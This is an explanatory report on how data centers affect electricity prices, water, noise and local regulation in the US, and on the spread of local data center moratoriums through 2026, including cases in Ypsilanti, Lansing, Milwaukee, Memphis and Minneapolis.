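Kansas City's existing data centers use six times as much energy as its municipal government, the city's chief environmental officer told a council committee in January, according to Smart Cities Dive. The energy efficiency group MEEA (2025) reported that the electric company Evergy expected a new Google data center to need six times as much power as Evergy's largest customer in the area, the city of Kansas City. Google's later Project Mica campus could need up to 500 MW, according to Axios' *Google confirms $10B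 Project Mica in KC* (2026). At 80 percent load, that would match the electricity use of more than 330,000 homes.

### How a new customer changes everyone else's bill

A household's electricity rate covers the cost of generating power and the fixed cost of power plants, lines and substations, and a large new customer affects both costs.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on fixed costs and sells 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so its fixed cost is $100 per MWh. A 100 MW data center then adds 0.7 million MWh of sales. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to about $88 per MWh, and everyone's rate can come down. If the utility has to spend more than an additional $70 million a year on plants and lines, and spreads that cost evenly, everyone's rate goes up.

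Extra demand for electricity usually raises the cost of generation, at least until someone builds new capacity. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand grows.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, by Watten, Bistline and Blanford, covers the full retail price of electricity. All three work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities. They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent, and that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered average residential prices by about 6 percent.

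Data centers may choose states with cheap power, which makes their effect on prices hard to measure. To get around this, the EPRI researchers used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways, but an 80-year-old road plan should have little direct effect on electricity prices today. Highways also attracted factories and warehouses, however, so the result depends on whether the researchers fully accounted for such differences.

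Kay and colleagues looked only at generation. They modeled which power plants would have run each hour without data centers, and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. The increase was above 10 percent in the region that includes northern Virginia. In most of Texas it was less than $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because the state has added so much new supply.

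By late 2025 the national increase was about $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour. If utilities passed all of it on, an average home would pay $5 to $21 more a year. By comparison, a 6 percent saving on a $150 monthly bill is $108 a year.

The two results are compatible because Kay and colleagues hold the supply of power plants fixed and leave out the cost of the grid, where much of the saving would come from. Data centers could have raised wholesale power prices and still lowered the average bill.

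The saving is much less certain for the huge projects that worried officials in January. Watten and colleagues warn that their data come from a period of fairly modest construction. The saving could shrink if turbines and transformers stay scarce, and could reverse if utilities expand for data centers that are never built. Kay and colleagues project that data centers could raise wholesale prices by about 20 percent by 2028 with moderate construction. The increase could reach 50 percent if developers build everything they have announced and run it constantly, which the researchers consider highly improbable.

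Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also concludes that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that the size of the proposed data centers may change that.

Residents who blame data centers for their current electricity bills may be wrong in many places. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists grid repairs, storms, wildfires and natural gas prices among the causes of recent price changes. In California, average electricity prices rose 40 percent from 2019 to 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, while data centers grew only modestly.

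### Paying for data centers before anyone builds them

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The price has been at least $325 in each of the three annual auctions since, even with temporary price caps.

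Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price from January through July 2026, to existing and expected data centers. An average home would pay about $110 a year for this if utilities passed on the full amount. The $10.48 excludes any effect of data centers on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission costs.

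Most of this money pays for capacity that data centers might need later. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion in costs in the December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers could pay for capacity meant for some projects that never open.

None of the cities that passed pauses in January is in PJM, so their residents do not pay these auction prices. But PJM's experience makes their officials' concern about future bills more reasonable. One city could do little to lower such prices, since a pause in a single suburb would hardly change a demand forecast that covers 13 states.

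### Who pays for the new equipment

State utility commissions generally decide how an investor-owned utility divides its costs between households and large customers. A Harvard Law paper from March 2025 reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and found that utilities often promise to protect households and then shift costs to them, according to KCUR (2026). Watten and colleagues found no sign of systematic cost-shifting in their price data. Both findings could be right, because cost-shifting by one utility might not show up in a statewide average.

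In *Will this raise my electric bill or strain the grid?*, the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, assures residents that households do not pay for large users' connections. The city cannot guarantee this, because the utility and state regulators set the terms. The city can require the electric company to confirm that it can serve a project without degrading residential service, but this confirmation, like Kansas City's utility letters, does not determine what other customers pay.

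Missouri addresses the price through a special rate for large customers. Evergy's *Missouri Metro Rate Review* explains that customers needing 75 MW or more must sign long-term contracts with large cancellation penalties, pay all the direct costs of their service, and pay a higher rate to help cover new infrastructure. Evergy originally applied for a rate for customers above 100 MW, according to an order from the Missouri Public Service Commission, which makes the final decision.

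The contracts protect other customers if a data center closes early. But the 75 MW threshold leaves out some large projects, such as a densely packed data center that draws 50 MW.

Kansas City, like any other party, can try to persuade the commission. In one filing, it argued that Evergy's 2026 plan for its future power supply did not match the community's clean energy goals. It also said that retiring the Hawthorn power plant would likely bring the region's ozone within the federal limit. Growth in data centers could make that retirement harder, since Kay and colleagues found that coal plants supply much of the additional power for data centers in parts of the Midwest.

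### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. In an open-loop system, much of the cooling water evaporates or leaves as wastewater, so the operator has to keep adding more. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid and uses fans or chillers to release the heat outdoors.

The method matters more than the size of the building. A presentation on the website of Barber County, Kansas, compares the options for a 100 MW data center:

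| Cooling method | Water use (gallons a day) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1 million to 3 million | Heaviest water use |
| Air | 12,000 | Higher electricity use |
| Liquid piped directly to the chips | Nearly zero | Higher cost and complexity |
| Computers immersed in liquid | Nearly zero | Complex maintenance and special hardware |

The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. For the 700,000 MWh in the earlier example, that comes to about 960,000 gallons a day, close to the bottom of the range for evaporative cooling. The department also mentions an air-cooled Google data center in Pflugerville, Texas, that used only about 10,000 gallons in 2024. The agency wants to attract business, and the example is a flattering one, but judging by the table, very low water use seems realistic.

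Data centers that use less water for cooling usually use more electricity, and often more fans. New Orleans's planners noted that some operators choose water cooling because it cuts their energy use. A council that requires closed-loop cooling to protect its wells may therefore increase the load on the grid and make the building louder.

A cooling rule that calls for a closed loop may still allow evaporation, because an operator can circulate liquid past the computers in a closed loop and then cool that liquid with an evaporative tower outside. The draft in DeKalb County, Georgia, would prevent this by ruling out evaporation. Solon Township, Michigan, asks for a closed loop or recycled water, which might allow the tower.

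The effect of a data center's water use depends on the local water system. Kansas City's system can treat 240 million gallons a day and currently produces 100 million to 120 million, Axios reported. At Barber County's water-use rates, a 500 MW campus with evaporative cooling would use 5 million to 15 million gallons a day. The city has enough spare treatment capacity for that, although the pipes near a particular site might be too small. A rural township that relies on groundwater could have far less water to spare.

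### Fans, generators and distance

Most of a data center's steady noise comes from its cooling fans and chillers. Backup diesel generators can be louder, but they normally run only during tests and power failures. A data center that generates its own electricity can have turbines or engines running all day.

For a source that is small compared with the distance to the listener, the reduction in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance). Moving the source from 300 to 500 feet away gives:

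20 × log₁₀(500 ÷ 300) ≈ 4.4 decibels

If a fan measures 65 decibels at 300 feet, it would measure about 61 at 500 feet. A neighbor would probably notice the difference, but it is modest, because a sound generally has to drop by about 10 decibels to seem half as loud. The fan's noise would fall to 55 decibels, DeKalb County's proposed nighttime limit, at about 950 feet, and to the 45 decibels in Solon Township's draft at 3,000 feet. Both places would measure at the property line, so an operator on an ordinary lot would need quieter equipment, walls or enclosures.

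Close to a long row of fans, noise falls with distance by only half as many decibels as it does from a single fan, so moving from 300 to 500 feet away would reduce it by 2.2 decibels. Walls and terrain can block some of the noise, and wind can carry it farther.

Reducing the amount of equipment also lowers noise. Halving the number of identical fans cuts noise by 3 decibels, and cutting the number to a tenth reduces it by 10. Madison lowered its proposed maximum floor area from 100,000 to 75,000 square feet, which reduces noise by only about 1.2 decibels if the equipment is equally dense. Widening the buffer from homes did more. The cap makes a much larger difference when the alternative is a hyperscale campus with more than 20 times the floor area.

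Standard decibel readings give little weight to low-pitched sound, which passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. A data center could therefore meet an ordinary noise limit and still keep people awake with its hum. A speaker in Solon Township raised this problem. A city could address it by setting separate limits for low frequencies.

New Orleans City Planning Commission staff wrote that the small data centers downtown make very little noise, but those facilities are a poor guide to how loud a hyperscale campus would be. Once the Saline Township campus is running, noise measurements around it should be much more useful to other Michigan communities.

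### What a size cap or buffer reaches

The power to deal with these concerns is divided roughly as follows, though the details vary by state:

| Concern | What a city can do through zoning | Who controls the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Require distance, walls and noise plans; limit size | The city, through its noise ordinance |
| Strain on the grid | Limit size; in some places, limit megawatts or require a utility letter | The electric utility and its regulator |
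| Electricity bills | Very little | Usually the state utility commission; federal regulators for wholesale markets |
| Water supply | Limit size; in some places, restrict the cooling method | The water utility and state agencies |

The City of Madison says that no Wisconsin municipality can regulate water use, energy use, energy sources or electricity rates. Wisconsin cities can regulate where a data center goes, the size of its building and lot, how much of the lot the building covers, and how far it must be from neighboring uses.

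Madison's proposed size cap would limit electricity use indirectly, but only loosely. With the same power per square foot as the Saline Township design, a 75,000-square-foot building could draw about 64 MW. Running at 80 percent of that, it would use as much electricity as about 42,000 homes. A buffer would not reduce electricity or water use, because neither depends on where a building stands on its lot.

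New Orleans has more authority over electricity than most cities because its council regulates the electric utility, Entergy New Orleans, with the help of its own utility regulatory office. The council can examine how a large customer would affect other customers' rates, and it has some power to act on what it finds. In December, council members proposed having Entergy testify about each data center, which would give them information they could use both as utility regulators and as city legislators.

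The planning staff saw the strain on utilities as the main problem. They learned from working with Entergy that downtown and some commercial and industrial areas have capacity for large new customers, while residential areas mostly do not. This is another reason the New Orleans East site, which was zoned for houses, was a poor choice.

Even New Orleans has no authority outside its city limits. Its council has no vote on Meta's data center in Richland Parish, which will use more power than the entire city, according to the planning staff. A developer who gives up on New Orleans may build elsewhere on the same regional grid. The city's residents would then avoid the noise and the strain on their water system, but they could still pay some of the regional electricity costs without receiving the tax revenue.

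Where the utility is publicly owned, local officials can also influence a project by negotiating directly with the developer. Those negotiations can still be difficult. Jeremy Ash, who manages the public utility in Wyandotte County, Kansas, said the utility would already have agreements with data centers if it "didn't care about the customer," KCUR reported in January 2026.

State electricity regulators may also take up water. *Direct Testimony of Geoff Marke* (2026), from Evergy's rate case, includes a section on water efficiency. Marke is the chief economist for Missouri's Office of the Public Counsel, which represents utility customers. A regulator that considered water and electricity together could weigh the tradeoff between them better than a city that controls neither.

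### Ypsilanti's water utility passes its own moratorium

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want to build a $1.2 billion, 220,000-square-foot computing center in Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The university is exempt from local zoning because it is public, so a zoning moratorium or buffer would not apply to the center.

But the university wanted water from the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority. On April 15, 2026, the township board unanimously asked the utility to pause service decisions for data centers. A week later, the utility's board approved a 12-month moratorium, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

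The pause covers midsize and hyperscale data centers, AI computing facilities and high-performance computing centers. The utility will not connect them, reserve capacity for them or issue letters promising to serve them. Meanwhile, it plans to study its water supply, wastewater capacity, customer rates and infrastructure costs, along with environmental effects and emergency planning.

The wastewater plant has 4 million to 5 million gallons a day of spare capacity, Michigan Public reported. A university official had said the computing center could use up to 500,000 gallons a day, and a separate project in Augusta Township might use 1 million. Together they would take about a third of the spare capacity if all of their water went to the sewers, and less if some evaporated. That is a lot for two customers, and the utility's last wastewater plan dates from 2018. But the figures do not quite support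 the claim by Township Supervisor Brenda Stumbo, who also sits on the utility's board, that two large data centers "could take our capacity just like that."

The day before the vote, the university had objected in a letter, which 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* quotes. The university argued that a utility may refuse service only for reasons such as a documented capacity shortage, a health problem or real difficulty in paying for the service. It pointed out that the utility's director had confirmed in 2025 that there was enough capacity for the project, which the university said would use 200,000 gallons a day. Another utility official had said that adding the data center would help hold down overall costs by spreading them more widely.

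Those earlier statements are awkward for the utility. The university also reasonably complained that the moratorium singled out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact." A factory that used just as much water could still connect. The utility could have avoided that objection by pausing connections for all new customers above a certain number of gallons a day. Its director, Luke Blackburn, believes the moratorium is lawful. Updating an eight-year-old plan before committing so much capacity is a sensible reason for a delay, but the utility would have to show that it was doing the studies, just as a city needs to show progress on its zoning rules.

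The university announced in August that it had chosen the site. The township then turned to the project's power supply. The plans included a substation with enough power for 80,000 homes, and the substation might require new transmission lines and towers (Gardner, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center*). The township board approved a 180-day pause on major electric infrastructure (Meerschaert, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure*).

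This pause may be harder to enforce than the one on water, because the electric company, DTE, answers mainly to state regulators. It is due to end in mid-February 2027, and the water moratorium in late April. According to Planet Detroit's *Ypsilanti Township data center site is 'highly archaeologically sensitive'* (2026), in November the university was still assessing the site for Indigenous remains, after state officials warned that the area was archaeologically sensitive. A building this size takes a long time to construct, so both pauses could expire before the university needs water or power. They could still delay the service agreements it would want before spending heavily on construction.

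## How the pauses spread in 2026, and why some governments refused them

The local governments that paused data centers in January 2026 were among roughly the first hundred in the country to do so. By early October, nearly 500 cities, towns and counties had passed a pause or a ban, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

### Counting the pauses

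*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) has the best figures for the start of the year. Bommarito, a legal researcher, collected about 4,400 local documents and found 222 moratoriums as of April 2026. Of the 213 with a recorded date, 130 came from the first four months of 2026, or about one a day, and 83 came from all earlier years. The number of data center pauses in those four months was probably a little lower than 130, because the inventory includes a few moratoriums that cover only other uses, such as solar farms, and some that governments had proposed but not adopted.

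*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the highest count, 632 places as of September 10. Adhikari's company, GatherGov, tracks the meetings, agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 local governments, so it can find a small township's vote that no newspaper covered. It may also count pauses that a council discussed but never adopted, which could explain why its figure is higher than the one Denver7 reported a month later. The true number in the fall was probably at least 500.

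Other counts are far lower. The *US Data Center Moratorium Tracker* (2026), run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital, listed 50 active pauses and four permanent bans in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. The tracker apparently had 69 entries, including proposals and expired pauses, but Deseret News (2026) reported all 69 as active. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, counted only 54 local pauses in a report at the end of July, according to S&P Global.

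These lower counts must leave out most of the pauses. Michigan alone had at least 52 by the end of June, and a Georgia Tech research center counted almost 40 in Georgia, Route Fifty reported. Together, those two states had more than the 76 the National League of Cities found nationwide, even though the league included failed attempts. The count in The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* is much more plausible for the early summer.

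| Date in 2026 | Count | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 222 | Pauses adopted or proposed, a few of them only on other uses | Bommarito |
| April | 54 | Active pauses and permanent bans | Tom's Hardware |
| Late June | More than 300 | Pauses and bans since 2023 | The Information |
| July 29 | 54 | Local pauses | S&P Global |
| August | 76 | Pauses and bans, adopted or attempted | Route Fifty |
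| September 10 | 632 | Places that paused, according to meeting records | Adhikari |
| October 7 | Nearly 500 | Places that passed a pause or ban | Denver7 |

In April, Ohio had the most entries in Bommarito's inventory (35), followed by Michigan (34) and Georgia (24). Bommarito traces each cluster to large projects proposed nearby. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centers, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*. Governors and state lawmakers had hesitated to follow New York's statewide pause, so local officials acted first. In California, cities and counties passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and late October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

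More governments also began to act before any developer arrived, which Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) called a new phase in data center politics. Bisnow reported that Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed a ban though no developer had shown interest in the town. Council members had little to fear from voters. In a Gallup poll in early March, seven in ten people opposed building AI data centers in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026).

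Many governments wrote their pauses carelessly. Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, some of which covered other kinds of energy projects, and found that 59 percent did not define the use they were stopping and 77 percent had no exemptions.

### Seattle, Cleveland, Lansing and Milwaukee

In January, New Orleans and Madison were the largest cities with a pause, but several bigger ones joined them over the summer and fall. On June 9, Seattle's council voted unanimously for a moratorium, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. WilmerHale uses the city as an example of governments pausing data centers while they write permanent rules. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously the same month for a 150-day pause over worries about electricity and water prices.

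Cleveland chose a much shorter pause. In July its council stopped approving new stand-alone data centers, and expansions of existing ones, for three months. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) says the city has no hyperscale data centers. The pause was due to end on October 16, and the council could extend it by up to three months. It is unclear whether the council did so.

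Lansing, Michigan, had spent months arguing over Deep Green's proposed downtown data center. The company withdrew in April, and Councilmember Ryan Kost drafted a moratorium the same month. Michigan Public reported that the council passed it 7-1 in July, for 182 days ending January 25, 2027. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu, who said she preferred to "not build the plane while I'm flying it," wanted a specific definition of data centers.

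Jeremy Garza, who cast the only vote against the pause, asked why the council was singling out data centers when other companies also cause noise and water problems. Lansing had a reason to pause only data centers if its code already had adequate rules for noisy factories but none for data centers. If its noise and water rules were weak for every industry, Garza was right that pausing one industry would miss much of the problem.

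Milwaukee's council voted 13-0 on October 13 for a one-year pause on new data centers and expansions. Unlike Madison's pause, it applies to buildings of any size. A developer's recent proposal for a vacant Walmart had included a 19,000-square-foot data center, just under the 20,000-square-foot threshold in an earlier draft of the city's rules. The developer dropped the data center after sustained opposition, Jannene reported.

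Milwaukee also lets developers build during the pause if they obtain a planned development, a kind of rezoning for one site that requires public hearings and the council's approval. For a developer willing to go through that process, the moratorium works much like Kansas City's requirement for approval.

These cities were mostly keeping out data centers smaller than hyperscale campuses. Milwaukee's planning manager did not expect any hyperscale campuses because the city has too little land, and Madison's planners had made a similar point about their city. The projects that caused trouble in Lansing and Milwaukee were much smaller and close to other buildings. A township usually has to decide whether it wants 1,000 acres of farmland to become a campus, while a large city more often decides what to do with an empty store or office tower.

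### Lowell Township and Memphis vote against a pause

By August, the National League of Cities had found only three places where a proposed moratorium had failed, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas.

The board of Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, Michigan, rejected a moratorium 5-2 in May. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion hyperscale campus in a local business park. Trustee Andy Vander Ziel, who voted no, said he was not an expert and wanted the township to consult people who were. The board then formed a committee to draft a data center ordinance, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers*.

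Many residents had asked for the pause, and when it failed, some booed and called for a recall of the members who had voted no. A pause would have given the committee time to work without the risk that the township would have to decide on Microsoft's project first. But it would have been riskier than in Meridian Township, which had no proposals and voted unanimously for a pause the next day, because Microsoft referred to its "application" in a statement. In Gibraltar, Michigan, a developer sued after the city paused data centers while the developer's application was pending.

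Memphis, Tennessee, was already a hotspot for data centers because of Elon Musk's AI company, and people debating data centers in other cities often cite the company's gas turbines there as a warning. On October 20, the city council voted against a long moratorium and adopted a shorter one, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a meeting on the subject had led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall, as Gainor and Reiss (2026) reported in *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*.

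CBS News reports that the rejected pause would have lasted one year, while Gainor and Reiss say 18 months. It is unclear how long the shorter pause lasts or how council members explained their votes. A long pause would probably have cost Memphis more than Cleveland, because companies were already building in Memphis.

### San Antonio and Minneapolis choose case-by-case approval

San Antonio's council voted on October 29 to require its permission before any new data center can be built (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*). Like Kansas City's ordinance, the requirement lets developers keep applying but removes their right to build wherever they meet the written standards.

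Minneapolis already had a moratorium and was trying to replace it. On November 12, its council voted 7-6 for rules that would allow new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, with council approval for each one. The rules were a compromise between members who wanted to ban data centers and members who thought a few could help fill an increasingly empty downtown, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to require case-by-case approval of new data centers* (2026).

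Councilmember Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted no, argued that when downtown buildings lose value, the tax bill "moves onto homeowners and renters." A few small data centers in empty buildings could shift some of that bill back downtown. Councilmember Aurin Chowdhury would have preferred a ban but supported case-by-case votes, partly because they would let the council consider whether a data center was for AI surveillance. Madison's officials believe their zoning code cannot make that distinction. A developer in Minneapolis might challenge a refusal that was based on it.

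Council members said Mayor Jacob Frey opposed case-by-case votes and might veto the ordinance. The council needed nine votes to override a veto, two more than the ordinance had received. It planned to meet on November 20, the day before the moratorium was due to expire, to deal with a possible veto. It is unclear what happened. If Frey vetoed the rules and the council neither overrode the veto nor extended the pause, Minneapolis went back to its old code, the outcome Madison is trying to avoid in January.

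Some governments choose case-by-case approval because they cannot impose a moratorium. Bommarito concludes that Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoriums, and West Virginia passed a law in 2025 against local pauses on data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, publicly decided that it had no power to impose a blanket moratorium. Instead, it stopped allowing data centers by right and required a special exception for each one.

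A council that votes on each project can also bargain with the developer, where state law allows it. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed data center, including money for transportation and environmental justice programs. The developer also agreed to hiring and wage targets. A city with a pause cannot get such an agreement until the pause ends, but a city that bargains before studying data centers may not know what to ask for.

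### Indianapolis reconsiders

Indianapolis first tried to regulate data centers without a pause. On July 1 it advanced SU-47, a special zoning district for them modeled on the city's rules for medium industrial development. Residents had also asked for a moratorium, but the city did not adopt one, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026).

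Less than six weeks later, the City-County Council advanced a pause on new data centers in Marion County, which includes the city. *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (Weddle, 2026) reported that the measure then went to the Metropolitan Development Commission for final approval. It is unclear whether the commission approved it, or when the pause would have ended.

The council's change of mind makes sense, because developers could keep applying under the old rules while officials finished the new district, as they had in Kansas City. But a pause in August could not have covered any applications already on file, because according to Bommarito, a 2025 Indiana law bars local governments from applying a moratorium to them.

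### Construction work, permanent jobs and taxes

The main economic objection to a pause is that a city gives up construction work and tax revenue. In Lansing, Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a plumbers and pipefitters union, told the council that a moratorium made it look "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Business and construction groups, including the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, warned Milwaukee that a pause could discourage investment and lead to lost jobs. President Donald Trump said in the summer that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center, he "would absolutely want it."

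The jobs argument is strongest for construction. Building a large campus takes years and employs many of the trades that Brown represents, so unions have good reason to want the work. Far fewer people work there afterward, and Bommarito puts the permanent staff of a hyperscale facility at 50 to 150. If Meta still expects only 500 permanent jobs at its $27 billion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, it is investing $54 million per job.

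The tax argument is stronger, at least for a small city, where the revenue could make up for a lot of noise. Officials in Mason, Michigan, expected $7.6 million a year from one data center, far more than the city's existing property tax revenue. Because a data center has few employees, it also brings few new residents who need schools and other services.

How much tax revenue a town keeps from a data center depends on tax breaks. State sales tax exemptions can be very large, as in Virginia, but they mainly reduce the state's revenue, and the local government can still collect property tax. A data center therefore often makes more financial sense for the local government than for the state. The local government can lose much of that advantage if it cuts the property tax, as Oracle asked Saline Township, Michigan, to do.

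Residents' and environmental groups mostly reply that the money is not worth the harm, or that a good developer will accept strict rules. Nicole Keway Biber of Clean Water Action gave Lansing's council a long list of conditions, including protection for drinking water and money set aside to eventually remove the building. If those conditions drove a developer away, she said, "then good." The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* presents a pause as a limited period for residents and officials to put such protections in place.

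Brad Clark, a Lansing resident, took a position between the two, telling the council to take the time it needed to write rules but not to use the pause to keep data centers out. A pause that only delays projects costs a city much less than one that drives them away. If a developer planning a project like the one near Mason waited out a 12-month moratorium, the city would lose about one year of revenue, or $7.6 million, but it would lose that amount every year if the developer went elsewhere. Most of the economic case against pauses therefore depends on whether developers wait or leave.

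### Whether pauses stop projects or move them

The best evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data center projects. In September it estimated that about 20 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity lay in areas under local restrictions, but that only 1.5 GW of this faced a delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that by mid-October the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21, or 11 percent, all in three projects.

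Most of the remaining projects either were legally protected from the pause or would not need the blocked approval until after the pause was due to expire. Lyon Township, Michigan, for instance, had already approved the campus there when its pause began.

This weakens the economic objection, since most communities with pauses seem to have lost little investment so far. It should also disappoint residents who expected a pause to stop a project already under way. But SemiAnalysis could only count projects it knew about, so its list would miss a developer who saw a moratorium and quietly looked in another county. Madison, where Cloverleaf had shown interest but not applied, could lose a data center this way without its officials knowing.

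Some of the clearest losses of projects happened without a pause. Deep Green left Lansing before the council had a moratorium to consider, and the developer in Milwaukee dropped its data center before the council voted. Bommarito cites an estimate that $64 billion of projects had been blocked or delayed by early 2025, when very few places had paused data centers. Public opposition can evidently drive a company away by itself, so a city that refuses a moratorium may still lose the project.

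Iceotope, which makes cooling equipment for data centers, argues that investment moves elsewhere when a community rejects a data center. That is plausible, because the large technology companies have kept increasing their spending. MS Solar Grid Data said it would build in another parish after New Orleans stopped it from building there. But a company's stated plan is weak evidence that it will build, and SemiAnalysis estimated delays but did not estimate how many projects moved.

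Moving should also get harder as more places adopt pauses. Kost told Lansing's council that a moratorium would not send businesses elsewhere, because many nearby communities had done the same. Michigan's pauses covered less than 3 percent of the state's land in May, so developers still had plenty of places to look, but far fewer of them had a large power line and enough land beside it. Aton points out that companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments and follow many different rules, which adds time and expense even where they can build.

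State freezes could delay far more construction than local pauses have. On September 21, Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits for data centers, including ones developers need to generate power on site. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to add nearly 30 percent of the country's new data center capacity in 2028 and consider a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. The state's grid operator plans to file an audit of proposed projects on December 10, but the state would still have to decide to resume issuing permits.
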